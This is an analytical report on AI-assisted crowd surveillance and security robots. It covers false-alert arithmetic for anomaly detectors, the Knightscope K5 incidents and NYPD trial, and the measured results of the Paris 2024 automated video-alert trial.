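Researchers usually summarise an anomaly detector's performance by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal frame higher than a randomly chosen normal one. AUC measures only how well the detector ranks frames, so an AUC of 0.9 does not mean 90% accuracy. Estimating a reviewer's workload also requires the threshold and the number of judgements an hour.

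If the scores of normal and abnormal scenes followed two bell curves of equal width, the software, with an AUC of 0.9 and a threshold that catches 90% of abnormal scenes, would also flag about 30% of normal ones. At one judgement every ten seconds, a single camera would produce about 107 false alerts an hour.

Suppose a much better product has a false positive rate of 1%. As long as nearly everything the cameras see is harmless, the calculation is simple:

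false alerts per hour = cameras × judgements per camera per hour × false positive rate

A camera that makes one judgement every ten seconds makes 360 an hour, so a 1% false positive rate would produce 3.6 false alerts an hour. Four robots with five cameras each would produce 72, or one every 50 seconds. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, checking them would take 36 minutes of every hour. To reduce false alerts to one an hour across all 20 cameras, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate to one in 7,200, about 0.014%.

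The real number could be lower, because software can merge repeated alerts about the same scene, and two cameras on one robot may record the same harmless scuffle. It could also be far higher. If the software assessed each person separately and each camera had ten people in view, the 72 would become 720. The alerts would also arrive unevenly. After a goal, thousands of people jump, shove and hug at once, so the queue of alerts would be longest when a real crush might be starting.

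A detector's benchmark score also depends on how familiar the scenes are. On unfamiliar scenes, Rashidi's simple detectors did no better than guessing and raised a median of 32,456 false alarms an hour, equal to about 90% of the 36,000 frames in that hour.

Because of this result, buyers should ask for the number of false alerts per hour at their own site and the share of real incidents caught at the same setting. The result doesn't show that DPR2 performs that badly. The French trial of automated video alerts around the Paris 2024 Games, which used fixed cameras, is one of the few with published field results.

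### What counts as suspicious

Micropolis and Dubai Police have given at least three descriptions of what their patrols detect. The company's list of functions in Robotics and Automation News (2025) includes analysing movement patterns to "detect anomalies". Aljawhari told Smart Cities Dive that the robots recognise disturbances in crowds. Dubai Media Office said an earlier vehicle could "detect criminal behaviour". The first description covers what is unusual, the second roughly what is dangerous, and the third what is unlawful.

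Behaviour is unusual if it is rare at that place and time, which software can estimate from enough video. It is dangerous if it could hurt someone. A man in fancy dress is unusual but harmless. A crowd that packs too tightly into the same exit after every match is usual and breaks no law, but it could kill people. Whether behaviour is unlawful depends on the law, and often on ownership, permission or intent, which a camera cannot record. A theft may look the same as a woman picking up her husband's rucksack.

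To call behavior "suspicious" is to guess from the context that something dangerous or unlawful may be going on. Software has to replace that guess with something it can measure, such as how fast someone moves or how long they wait.

Micropolis's representative gave suspicious running late at night as an example of what the company's smaller robot detects. After an evening match, though, many fans run to catch the last train. The software could learn to ignore people running towards a station, but then it would also ignore a pickpocket who ran the same way.

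Two friends wrestling after a goal can produce the same stick figures as a real fight, with raised arms, fast contact and somebody on the ground. If the software waits to see whether people let go, it delays the alert while the victim of a real fight is being hurt, so no setting is right for both cases. Training on staged fights may make this worse, because the classifier learns what a fight looks like from people who are only pretending.

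For people with disabilities, errors can start earlier in the process. A pose estimator may misplace the legs of someone in a wheelchair, and a model of normal movement may flag harmless, lawful movements, such as an uneven gait or sudden involuntary arm movements, because its training video contained few of them.

The Kuala Lumpur robot can detect people lying on the ground, who the security company's chairman says "may require assistance or pose a security concern". Those possibilities call for opposite responses. An alert labelled "security concern" could send a guard to confront somebody who is having a seizure, whereas "person on the ground" lets the controller decide whether the person needs help or poses a threat.

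Waiting alone is perhaps the hardest behaviour to judge, because there is so little to observe. The Citizens Bank campus has playing fields and paths open to the public, so a parent waiting for football practice to end could easily look like a loiterer. At a stadium gate, a fan whose friend has the tickets may stand in the same spot for 20 minutes, and so may a ticket tout or someone studying the guards' routine. A longer time limit would prevent some false alerts but would not distinguish between these three people.

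Asylon's co-founder told ASIS International that the company had learned what looks suspicious at one logistics customer's site. This approach makes sense for a warehouse yard, where most nights are alike, but it is harder to use at a stadium, which may host a family match one week and a concert the next.

All these examples suggest that some groups will get more false alerts than others, but there is little evidence of how large the differences are. Neither Micropolis nor DEEP Robotics has published error rates by age, skin colour or disability. The observation-quality study gives an indirect reason for concern. If image quality affects the score, people whom the software tracks badly, perhaps because they are short, partly hidden or in a wheelchair, may be judged less reliably whatever they do. This is an inference, because the study did not compare such groups.

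An overall error rate would not reveal that the software wrongly flags one group more often than others. Suppose that wheelchair users make up 1% of a crowd and that the software wrongly flags 5% of them, against 1% of everyone else. The overall false positive rate would be 1.04%, barely above 1%, but a wheelchair user would be five times as likely to have a guard come over. To detect such differences, testers would have to film different people doing the same ordinary things and publish a separate rate for each group.

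### What changes when the camera moves

Microspot began on fixed cameras, where the background stays still and most movement in the picture comes from people and vehicles. Putting it on a robot vehicle was a significant change, because everything in the picture moves when the robot does.

Software can try to subtract the robot's own movement. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), which is about teaching robots manual skills, subtracts the average motion of background points from the motion of the object, but some background motion remains. A crowd makes the correction harder because nearby things shift across the picture faster than distant ones, and much of the background is people walking in different directions.

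A walking humanoid such as Hangxing No. 2 probably has a less stable camera view than the four-wheeled DPR2. *Motion Focus Recognition in Fast-Moving Egocentric Video* (2026) contrasts vehicle-mounted cameras, which move fairly steadily, with cameras that people wear, where head movements and body sway make the view unstable. The researchers did not test patrol robots.

People in a crowd also block the camera's view of one another. Fixed cameras have this problem too, but they can be mounted high on a wall, while a robot's camera sits at roughly the height of a person or a car. When someone passes behind a group and reappears, the tracker may treat them as a new person and restart their waiting time from zero. A robot can move to get a better view if it has room and if the software or an operator detects that something is hidden.

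Fixed rules are much less simple on a robot that moves. On a fixed camera, staff can draw a line across the picture and set an alert for anyone who crosses it. Chen (2025), in *Hangzhou AI Traffic Robot Hits the Streets*, describes Hangxing No. 2's predecessor working at a single junction, where it matched its gestures to the traffic lights. A robot that stays at one junction can keep using much the same lines.

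A patrolling robot has to store the line on a map instead, and constantly work out where it is and which way it is facing. If it misjudged its direction by two degrees, a person 30 metres away would appear about a metre from their true position, enough to make a spectator on the pavement seem to be in the road.

A robot's movement also makes it harder to apply rules based on time. The earlier Dubai patrol vehicle travelled at 5 to 7 kilometres an hour, so it would cover a 30-metre stretch in about 15 to 22 seconds. That is too short to establish that someone has loitered for ten minutes or that a bag has been unattended for one. The robot could stop and wait, but the rest of its route would then go unwatched. It could also return later to check whether the same person was still there, but the software would have to recognise individuals by their clothes or faces, so behaviour detection would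 depend partly on identifying people.

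## The Knightscope K5: accidents, unanswered calls and a police trial

The Knightscope K5 is an egg-shaped robot on wheels, about 1.5 metres tall, that has patrolled American shopping centres, parks and a subway station. One injured a toddler in 2016, and another failed to connect a woman to the police in 2019. The New York police tried one in 2023, with an officer beside it. None of this happened at a mass event, but a robot at a stadium could fail in the same ways. Better checking of alerts would not have helped the toddler or the woman, because the software raised no alert in either case.

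### A toddler at a shopping centre

On 7 July 2016, a K5 weighing about 136 kilograms collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. His mother told ABC7 New York that the robot hit his head, that he fell face down, and that it "did not stop and it kept moving forward". His parents said it ran over his right foot, which swelled. He had a scraped leg but no broken bones.

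Knightscope (2016) published a different account six days later, in which the boy ran towards the robot and it veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front, the robot stopped, and he fell. The robot resumed its patrol once his parents had fetched him and the path was clear.

Both sides accept that the robot and the boy collided and that he had minor injuries. They disagree about whether the robot stopped and whether it ran over his foot. Stacy Stephens of Knightscope argued in KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* that the robot would have recorded a motor fault and vibration if it had run over someone, and that it recorded neither. The boy's mother called this "totally not true". She said she had seen the robot go over his foot and had stood in front of it, trying to push it back.

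The missing vibration alert is weaker evidence than Stephens suggested. It counts against the mother's account only if the sensor reliably reacts to a toddler's foot under a wheel, and Knightscope's report cites no test of that. The swollen foot fits her account somewhat better. If she is right, the robot failed to detect its own collision.

Knightscope said the K5 had nearly 30 sensors, including lasers and sonar, with a range from under an inch to over 300 feet. Crowe (2016), in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, reports that the shopping centre wanted them to detect abnormal noises, sudden environmental changes and known criminals. Knightscope's own account is that the robot detected the boy and tried to avoid him, but he changed direction and they collided. Toddlers often change direction, and so do adults in a crowd.

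The whole incident lasted a few seconds, according to Knightscope. To intervene, a remote operator would have had to be watching that robot, understand what was happening and stop it within that time. The company's report doesn't mention any such operator.

The shopping centre docked its robots. Knightscope apologised for a "freakish accident" and invited the family to its headquarters. It also said its robots had operated for more than 35,000 hours without a reported incident, but the parents said a guard had told them about another child hurt days earlier.

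The risk to a crowd depends on how many people come close to the robot, so hours are the wrong unit for measuring it. If, hypothetically, one close encounter in 10,000 caused a minor injury, a robot that passes close to 200 people a day would injure someone about every 50 days. At a stadium gate where 10,000 fans squeeze past, it would injure about one person per match.

### Speed limits, sensors and stop buttons

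A low speed limit is probably the most useful precaution. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), a watchdog's review of police surveillance tools, gives the K5's weight as 398 pounds (about 180 kilograms) and its top speed as 3 miles an hour. At that speed it would have about 12 times the kinetic energy of the lighter 2016 robot at its typical 1 mile an hour, and it would travel 1.3 metres during one second of human reaction time, compared with 0.45 metres at the lower speed. But even at low speed, a wheel that rolls onto a foot presses down with a large part of the robot's weight.

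Contact sensors work only once the robot has touched somebody, and they need a threshold for how much contact makes it stop. In a dense crowd, where coats and bags constantly brush against the robot, a sensitive setting would keep it standing still, but a less sensitive one might miss a small child. Stopping may not end the harm if a wheel is already on someone's foot. People can also trip over a stationary 180-kilogram robot, especially if those behind them keep pushing.

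A bystander can use a stop button on the robot only if they know where it is and can reach it. Pranksters can also press it and leave the robot stuck in an exit. A remote stop depends on an attentive operator and a working radio link. An escort with a stop control avoids most of these problems but still needs a moment to react.

In 2017, a K5 in Washington, D.C., failed to detect a set of stairs and drove into a fountain. If a K5 made the same mistake on a stadium staircase, it could fall onto people below.

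Robot dogs are lighter, but the Department of Investigation found strong warnings in a Boston Dynamics user guide for Spot. People must stay at least two metres away while it operates. It can collide with them even when obstacle detection is on, and it can fall on stairs or slippery surfaces or after losing its signal. A circle with that radius covers about 12.6 square metres, enough for some 25 people at two per square metre. A few officers might keep that space clear on a quiet concourse, but they could hardly do so at an exit after a match. Following the guide therefore means keeping Spot out of dense crowds. The fans who touched Guadalupe's K9-X robots were closer than two metres, although those robots appear to come from another manufacturer, with its own instructions.

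The main international safety standard for such machines is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition was for "personal care robots", according to DIN's *Robotics* (2024). The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends to professional and commercial service robots and sets requirements based on the conditions for physical contact with people. It also covers functional safety, which broadly means that protective functions such as an emergency stop must work reliably. In June 2026 it was still a final draft awaiting formal approval. An earlier draft, CEN's *Robotics* (2024), contained no requirements for robots in road traffic, which matters for vehicles like Dubai's DPR2.

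A manufacturer can use the standard to make a robot less likely to hurt the people it touches, but not to determine how many people will be around the robot on match day or whether the organiser should send it into that crowd.

### The button in Huntington Park

In June 2019, the police in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, began using a K5 in the city's Salt Lake Park. They named it HP RoboCop, and it had "POLICE" written on its body. When a fight broke out in the car park, Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button repeatedly, according to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019). She heard only ringing and an instruction to step out of the way. Thinking it might need to see her face, she crouched in front of the camera.

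Her companion then dialled 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance crew took away a woman with a bleeding head. The robot continued along its route, humming a tune and occasionally asking visitors to keep the park clean.

The police chief, Cosme Lozano, told NBC News that the button was not yet connected to his department. Calls went to Knightscope, and only Knightscope could watch the live video. NBC News does not report whether anyone at the company noticed Guebara's call. Lozano said the department was still developing its procedures, so it had not advertised these features or put up signs about the robot. But a button on a robot marked "POLICE" already suggests that pressing it will reach the police, and a sign reading "In an emergency, call 911" would have been accurate and inexpensive.

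The police had been less cautious in a report to the city council, writing that the K5 could "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal", as quoted in MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*. The same records describe alerts for faces, number plates and phones on a blacklist, which is a much more limited ability.

Stephens confirmed to NBC News that public uncertainty about the robot's abilities was integral to its value as a deterrent. Someone planning a crime might overestimate the robot and go elsewhere. This may well work, but victims and witnesses may also overestimate it and waste time on it when they should be phoning for help. One visitor to the park asked NBC News whether she should still call 911.

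Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) says that people could use the button to reach police dispatchers immediately. It also reproduces a police analysis in which the robot operated "at full capacity" from June to December 2019. That is hard to reconcile with Lozano's statement, published in October, that neither the button nor the live video was connected to the police.

The analysis credits the robot with a drop in crime reports from 48 to 26 compared with the same months of 2018. It doesn't compare the park with another one, and construction blocked part of the site in 2019, which may have kept visitors away. It mentions requests for help through the button but doesn't give the number of presses or answered calls, so readers can't tell whether the button worked.

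A person who presses an emergency button has already detected the incident, so her message now has to reach somebody who can help. Messages between people can also fail to get through, as one did when staff cancelled a gun alert at a Maryland school, but a caller at a robot may not know who is supposed to answer. The robot should stop when someone presses the button, send its location and make clear whether a person has picked up. If nobody answers within a few seconds, it should play an instruction to phone the emergency services. Before the gates open, event staff should test the connection from the robot to the actual dispatcher, and cover the button if the test fails. They should also expect false calls, since children tend to follow these robots around.

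### Six hours a night at Times Square

Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, launched the police trial of a K5 on 22 September 2023. The robot was to patrol the main area of the Times Square subway station, away from the platforms, from midnight to 6 a.m. for two months. An officer would accompany it at all times, and a button would connect passengers to a live person. The station is the busiest in the system but is usually quiet at those hours, so the trial could reveal little about dense crowds.

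The robot did not scan for suspicious behaviour. *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023), the NYPD's policy for the robot, states that it used neither face recognition nor video analytics, apart from video sensors for avoiding obstacles. Thermal sensors would alert staff to dangerously high temperatures. Adams said the video would be available after an emergency or crime, a use that does not require anyone to watch it live. He also said the robot would not record audio, but the Department of Investigation found that it kept video and acoustic data for 30 days.

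The escort was a sensible answer to both earlier failures. An officer can pull a child out of the way, and a passenger who needs help can speak to the officer. But it saves no staff and leaves the robot with little to do beyond recording.

Chris Sommerfeldt of the New York Daily News reported that the patrols ended in early December and that the robot then sat in storage for two months while the city still had a contract for it. A spokesman for the mayor said the city was reviewing options for its next deployment. In February 2024, the police told NBC New York that the K5 had "completed its pilot deployment", and later told the Department of Investigation that they had no plans to use it again.

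They never explained why. The department asked for records of the trial's outcome and received only a deployment plan, dated two weeks after the trial began. Outsiders therefore don't know how often passengers pressed the button or whether the officer ever had to stop the robot.

In May 2026, Dublin, Ohio, ended a planned two-year trial of a K5 in a downtown park after less than ten months. A city spokeswoman told 404 Media that the robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. San Antonio's airport declined to lease one after a one-month test in 2024, during which the robot had trouble navigating and responded poorly to door alarms. *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, an article by 404 Media and Proof News, counts at least 21 American security-robot programmes since 2015, of which at least 13 have ended. Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana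 Li, declined to discuss the cancelled programmes but said that combining technology and people "can be very powerful". The company has bought a firm that supplies human guards.

### What New York's disclosure law required

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology. The public then has 45 days to comment. If the police enhance an existing technology or use it in a new way, they only have to publish an addendum to an old policy, with no public comment.

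The police chose an addendum for the K5 and published it on 11 April 2023, the day they announced the robot. They presented the K5 that day as a "new policing technology", but by September they said it used "technology already in existence".

Civil rights groups wrote in a letter published by the privacy organisation EPIC (2023) that the April announcement violated the act. Legal Aid Society's *NYPD POST Act Compliance Failures* (2023), a complaint to the police inspector general, argued that the police owed the public a new policy and a chance to comment. The inspector general, part of the Department of Investigation, agreed with the critics about the police's Spot robot dogs but found that an addendum was enough for the K5. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, accuses the police of exploiting the act's flexible provisions to avoid disclosure, a charge that the inspector general's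 findings support more for the robot dogs than for the K5.

The ruling on the K5 makes sense if the law is only about collecting data, since the police already had cameras and microphones. The K5 was new because it put them on a 180-kilogram machine that drove itself among passengers. The inspector general did fault the police for stating in their K5 policy that there were "no known health and safety issues", a stock phrase in most of their 36 policies, even though the accidents with the toddler and the fountain had been widely reported.

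The policy also required a request and a supervisor's approval for each use, but the deployment plan let the robot patrol every night once the Chief of Transit had approved the route. Because there were so few records, the inspector general could not tell whether the police had followed their other rules.

The act requires ten kinds of information, including a technology's capabilities, data storage, staff training and any safety tests, but it doesn't require the police to report whether the technology works. They could have complied without publishing how many calls from the button were answered. In the Legal Aid Society's *Statement in Response to Reporting that the NYPD Subway Robot* (2024), the lawyer Shane Ferro called the robot an "unnecessary expense and public gimmick", and the police have published nothing that would refute her.

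The city amended the act in 2025, and the police revised their policy to comply. NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2026) no longer covers patrol robots, but its safety section now refers to a search of manufacturers' warnings and academic research for physical hazards. This is better than a stock phrase, but the same search could have missed the 2016 collision, which became public because the boy's parents went to a television station.

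## The Paris 2024 trial of automated video alerts

Between April and December 2024, French police forces and transport operators tested automated video alerts at 33 events, including the Paris Olympics and Paralympics. At its largest, the trial covered about 800 cameras in some 70 places. It used fixed cameras and no robots, but a patrol robot at a stadium would depend on the same process from alert to response. The trial is probably the fullest public measurement of how that process performs at mass events.

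The Paris police, the metro operator RATP, the national railway SNCF and the city of Cannes each ran their own tests. Cannes used software from Videtics, and the others used a product from its competitor Wintics.

### What the law allowed

A law of 19 May 2023 let these organisations analyse live video at sports, leisure and cultural events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorise each use, for up to a month. A decree limited the software to detecting eight things: an abandoned object, a weapon, a person or vehicle going the wrong way, a person or vehicle in a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, a crowd movement, excessive crowd density, and a fire.

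The law banned face recognition and any link to other personal data. An alert could only draw attention to a camera and could not by itself justify a decision about a person. The trial therefore had a human in the loop, but as Cannes found, the law could not ensure that this person had time to review every alert.

According to the Comité d'évaluation, the software did not analyse behaviour or emotions. Most of the eight events are defined by where something is, how many people there are or which way they are moving. The trial attempted much less than the "unusual behaviour" that Guadalupe says its robots detect, or the fights and thefts that Dubai Police say DPR2 recognises. Software for those tasks would probably have done worse under the same conditions. The law also allowed video from drones, but the government excluded them because it considered the technology too immature. The trial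 therefore produced no evidence about moving cameras, which make detection harder.

The committee had an independent chair, and its members included parliamentarians, experts in data protection and technology, and representatives of the police, RATP and SNCF. The system's users collected most of the figures. Because they had an interest in good results, the poor results they reported are easier to believe.

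### Fourteen useful alerts in the metro

RATP ran the software on up to 300 video streams at a time during 20 days of the Olympics. It counted how many alerts were technically correct and how many were operationally useful:

| Event | Alerts | Technically correct | Operationally useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden zone | 1,546 | 1,222 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 2 |
| Excessive crowd density | 346 | 305 | 1 |
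| Total | 2,085 | 1,569 | 14 |

About 75% of the alerts were technically correct, but only 14, or 0.67%, were useful. Fewer technical errors would hardly have helped. Even if the software had raised no false alerts, only 14 of the remaining 1,569, or 0.9%, would have been useful.

RATP attributes this to the large number of security and event staff in its stations during the Games. Its own employees also triggered alerts when they entered the tunnels. One harmless situation can also produce many alerts. RATP had the supplier cut the minimum gap between identical alerts from one camera to 30 seconds to avoid missing anything important. At that setting, a maintenance team working in a forbidden zone for an hour could in principle trigger 120 correct but useless alerts.

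The Comité d'évaluation also mentions 62 cases that metro reviewers passed to the security control room. This figure has no dates attached and seems to cover all of the metro's tests, including the 14 cases from the Olympics and seven from the Paralympics. That would leave 41 from other events, such as concerts, which would fit the committee's view that the software was less useful during the Olympics, when there were police everywhere, than at ordinary events.

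RATP calls all 62 "operational interventions", but the committee writes that only some of them led staff to intervene. The committee's description is safer, since the control room still had to check each case and decide whether to send anybody.

### Abandoned objects at railway stations

SNCF's software raised 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, of which 168 were false. The software had mistaken station furniture for luggage in 94 cases, and reflections, puddles or patches of light in 35. Another 81 alerts correctly reported an object with nobody beside it, but the object was cleaning equipment. SNCF considered the remaining 21 alerts, about 8% of the total, relevant.

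Even this low share might be useful. SNCF says it sets up a security cordon for about 14,000 abandoned objects a year, and has 20 minutes after finding one to investigate where it came from. An early alert improves the chance that the owner is still in the station. A reviewer who dismisses a dozen alerts about buckets to find one suitcase in time may save hundreds of passengers a long delay. However, the trial provided little evidence of this benefit, because only one abandoned-object alert led to an intervention, at the Gare du Nord during the Paralympics.

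Alerts about people in forbidden zones led to SNCF's other six interventions. In the most serious case SNCF describes, the software flagged a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, who was willing to crawl under a locomotive. The reviewer alerted station security, and the police caught the person further along.

SNCF received 989 alerts during the Olympics and says that more than 80% were correct, but its other figures imply at most 78%. It reports 660 correct forbidden-zone alerts for all its events together. Even if all of those came from the Olympics, adding the 102 correct object alerts and 5 density alerts would give only 767. The difference is small, but anyone who quotes precision figures from the trial should know that the users' own totals do not always agree.

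### The Paris police and an island in the Marne

The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. During the Paralympics, they recorded 431 detections, 401 of which concerned crowd density. Forty-five detections were false, and 55 (about 13%) led the control room to act.

This figure does not measure the same thing as the metro's 0.67%, although it looks far better. The committee does not define "action". Elsewhere it attributes only one police intervention to the software, for an intrusion, and reports that density alerts required none. The 55 actions may therefore have included much smaller steps, such as checking another camera.

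The intervention took place at Vaires-sur-Marne, a water-sports venue east of Paris with a large, uninhabited island nearby that the police could not patrol constantly. The software monitored areas that were closed to the public and that officers on bicycles could reach fairly quickly. The police also used drones to check alerts, a job close to the one Boston Dynamics proposes for Spot.

The software was most useful in places like this, with too few staff to watch the whole area but enough to respond in time. SNCF chose its stations on the same principle, leaving out those near the Stade de France, which already had plenty of guards, and those where nobody could have arrived soon enough to stop a person crossing the tracks. A stadium concourse on match day usually has stewards and police everywhere, so it is one of the less promising places for automated alerts.

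### One alarm every 30 seconds in Cannes

Cannes used its software on 17 cameras during the film festival of 14–26 May 2024. It raised 37,194 alarms in 13 days. One municipal police officer was on duty at a time, around the clock, so an alarm arrived on average about every 30 seconds:

13 days × 86,400 seconds ÷ 37,194 alarms ≈ 30 seconds

The officers processed 25,639 of them, or 69%. None required anyone to go to the scene.

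If the officers had worked without a pause, they would have spent about 44 seconds on each alarm they processed. This was longer than the average gap between alarms, so they could not keep up. Over an eight-hour shift, the officer would process roughly 650 of about 950 alarms. A real emergency among the rest would either wait in a growing queue or go unreviewed, and nobody knows what the 11,555 unprocessed alarms contained.

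Working conditions made the overload worse. Officers had to keep a register by hand at a separate workstation, where they could not do anything else. They found the system discouraging, and the city concluded that the officers assigned to it would have been more useful elsewhere.

Later that year, Cannes tried the software again at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and the Christmas market. The marathon test went badly because the software had its directions reversed, and Videtics could not fix the fault before the race ended. At the awards, poor coordination with the organisers led to alert zones being set in the wrong places.

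The Christmas market went much better. The city chose lower fixed cameras with suitable resolution and raised the alarm threshold. The market also lasted long enough for staff to adjust the settings while it ran. Videtics provided an on-call service, and the national police assigned an officer who knew the area and the local staff. An electronic log replaced the handwritten one, and extra screens let officers do other work between alarms.

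At the festival, the weapon detector reacted to outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, but missed some of the guns that police officers wore close to their bodies. It detected soldiers' rifles at the market and a sword at the funfair. Officers who went to check the sword found an unsharpened katana that someone had won as a prize. Nobody went to the scene for any other alert in the Cannes tests.

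The evidence for the improvement is mainly what officers and their managers told a member of the Comité d'évaluation, and they also said that many alerts were still wrong. But their account is plausible, because every change they describe would make alarms rarer or easier to handle. The software did not learn from experience during the trial, because the government had ruled out products that do. Most of the improvement came from the people who positioned the cameras and adjusted the settings.

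### Where the false alerts came from

Perspective caused many of the early errors. Staff drew each forbidden zone on a flat picture, where the head and shoulders of someone standing safely on a platform may appear over the track. The software then reported a person on the rails. SNCF also had trouble with trains, because passengers getting on and off passed through the detection zone.

Weather and light caused other problems. The operators had set up their cameras in fine weather, and when the Olympics began in heavy rain, they had to switch some off for a time. The software performed much worse at night, even with infrared. At Vaires-sur-Marne, insects, animals and branches moving in the wind triggered intrusion alerts. The fire detectors reacted to headlights, illuminated signs and sunlight reflected in fountains.

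A knock, vandalism or maintenance work could also shift a camera slightly, so that its detection zone covered the wrong part of the scene. This caused both false alerts and missed events until someone set it up again. The operators therefore avoided cameras that reviewers could turn or zoom. Mounting cameras higher protected them from damage but made people smaller in the picture and detection less reliable.

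The software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects. A reviewer can correct that mistake at a glance, but even an attentive reviewer does not stop the alerts from repeatedly directing security staff's attention to people who have done nothing except stay in one place.

The Paris police dropped alerts for people on the ground after a fall before operational use because they worked so badly. The software confused people with objects of similar size, and in Cannes it mistook the pavement for a person. In a crowd, fall alerts may be the ones organisers want most.

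### Crowd density and the price of fewer alerts

Crowd density detection looks like one of the trial's technical successes. Of the metro's density alerts, 88% were correct, as were all five of SNCF's during the Olympics. Staff marked a zone in the picture and chose a threshold, and the software estimated how many people were inside. A typical threshold was more than ten people at a density of over five per square metre, which in a 20-square-metre zone means more than 100 people.

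High thresholds partly explain the good results. Operators often set them high to avoid disturbing reviewers, so the software reported only the clearest cases. Cannes received no density alerts during the festival. A density of four people per square metre at a gate would not have triggered one, even if the crowd was growing quickly and staff still had time to open another exit.

Undercounting makes a high threshold riskier. The software had difficulty distinguishing people who stood very close together, especially when the police had placed the cameras high up. Suppose the true density is six people per square metre and the software misses one person in five. It would calculate 4.8, just below the threshold, and raise no alert. The error is likely to be largest in the densest crowds, where alerts are most important.

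RATP was equally cautious about crowd movements. It set the minimum speed so high that the software reported none during the Olympics, after a single alert at an earlier Taylor Swift concert. There may have been no running or surging crowds, or the software may have failed to report them. SNCF received only two such alerts, and its software could mistake a group of people walking calmly in the same direction for a dangerous movement.

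Reviewers notice immediately when a higher threshold cuts false alerts, but they cannot see the real events that the system no longer flags. An organiser who relies only on their feedback will therefore tend to set the threshold too high.

A safer way to reduce the workload is to silence a faulty camera briefly while leaving the others alone. Reviewers at SNCF wanted to do this, but could not switch cameras off or change their zones without an interior ministry official present. That rule made the system harder to misuse, but it also left reviewers with alarms they already knew to be false.

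### The events that nobody counted

None of the figures above measures how many real incidents the software missed, because the users rarely had the staff to check. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked for sample checks, but only some users did them, and only occasionally.

SNCF compared the alerts with incidents that staff had reported to its command post, and found no missed event that the software should have caught. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison could not detect incidents that staff also missed. SNCF also examined the crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, when the software raised no density alert. Passengers would call this a missed event, but the software made no error, because none of the cameras set up for density alerts could have seen the crowding.

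At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols entering its zone on the day of a committee visit. The police did not make the obvious check, whether other patrols had entered undetected, until the committee asked. No other patrols had entered, so the software had missed none, but two patrols are a very small test.

The committee would have liked staff to leave bags, simulate fires and enter forbidden zones to see how the software reacted. Such tests cost little and would have given at least a rough estimate of sensitivity. RATP considered staging crowd movements with employees in a closed station, but decided against it because it was unsure whether the law permitted analysis outside a real event. This legal uncertainty made it harder to assess whether the software protected the public.

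### What reviewers saw and how they trained

Reviewers received the type of event, the camera and the time, but no mark on the picture to show what had triggered the alert. Both products could display such a mark during setup, but not in operation. Some SNCF reviewers struggled to identify the cause and had to search the picture and nearby cameras for it.

The users disagreed about whether to add such a mark. RATP was interested, but SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the picture without the software influencing them. The Cannes police also stressed that officers should search actively.

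Both sides have a point. An outline saves time and makes silly errors obvious, such as a box around a puddle. It may also encourage automation bias, because a reviewer who looks only inside the box may accept the software's interpretation or overlook something more important beside it. But hiding the outline does not make reviewers independent, since they already know from the words "abandoned object" what to look for, and they may wrongly dismiss a correct alert if they cannot find the reason for it. A sensible compromise would be to show the plain picture first and let the reviewer call up the outline. The disagreement remains a matter of opinion because nobody tested this compromise or compared reviewers' decisions with and without an outline.

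Training was short. RATP gave its reviewers about an hour on the software, plus a session on data protection. The Paris police gave theirs two hours on settings and record-keeping, with nothing specific on ethics or civil liberties. SNCF provided three two-hour modules, including an ethics module that the law did not require, and Videtics trained the Cannes officers for a day at each event. This training was enough to operate the software, which most users found easy, but knowing when to distrust it is harder. The Comité d'évaluation suggests that future training should explain how staff should treat alerts.

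RATP reviewed alerts the most thoroughly. Its reviewers worked in a separate room, checked doubtful alerts in pairs and looked at neighbouring cameras. If they still suspected a problem, they contacted the security control room, which decided whether to send anyone. RATP chose this arrangement because the control room had no space for the extra screens, not as a safeguard.

Under this arrangement, fewer than 1% of the Olympic alerts reached the people who dispatch staff, which gives little support to the fear that reviewers would approve whatever the software reported. The more plausible danger here is that a reviewer dismisses a real alert after hundreds of pointless ones. Nobody rechecked a sample of the dismissed alerts to see whether that had happened.

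### What users and critics concluded

Most reviewers at RATP and SNCF liked the system. Five of six SNCF video operators wanted the tests to continue, and one said the false alerts did not bother him because he always understood the reason for them. But all the SNCF staff involved were volunteers, who may have been keener than their colleagues. Paris police officers were more divided. One told the committee that the technology was "perhaps the future, not the present". RATP also reported that it had halved its response time, measured from the alert, which would help in the few cases that needed a response.

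Staff proposed many further uses. Those RATP wanted included detecting fights and following individuals without biometrics, and one employee wanted to find unlicensed street vendors. SNCF operators suggested automatic searches for particular people.

Civil liberties groups had predicted this kind of expansion. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights organisation, told the committee that the Games were a pretext for introducing a technology that would lead to more intrusive ones, including face recognition. It also argued that the software might process biometric data when it analysed the outline of a person's body. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, feared that operators would follow the machine's prompts instead of looking for danger themselves, and that authorities would use the software to justify having fewer staff on the ground.

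The committee found no breach of the law's substantive limits and no discriminatory use, and it did not accept that the data were biometric. It did find a procedural failure. The prefect's order for the start of the Olympics was dated 25 July, but the police published it five days later, so nobody could have challenged it in court before the opening ceremony.

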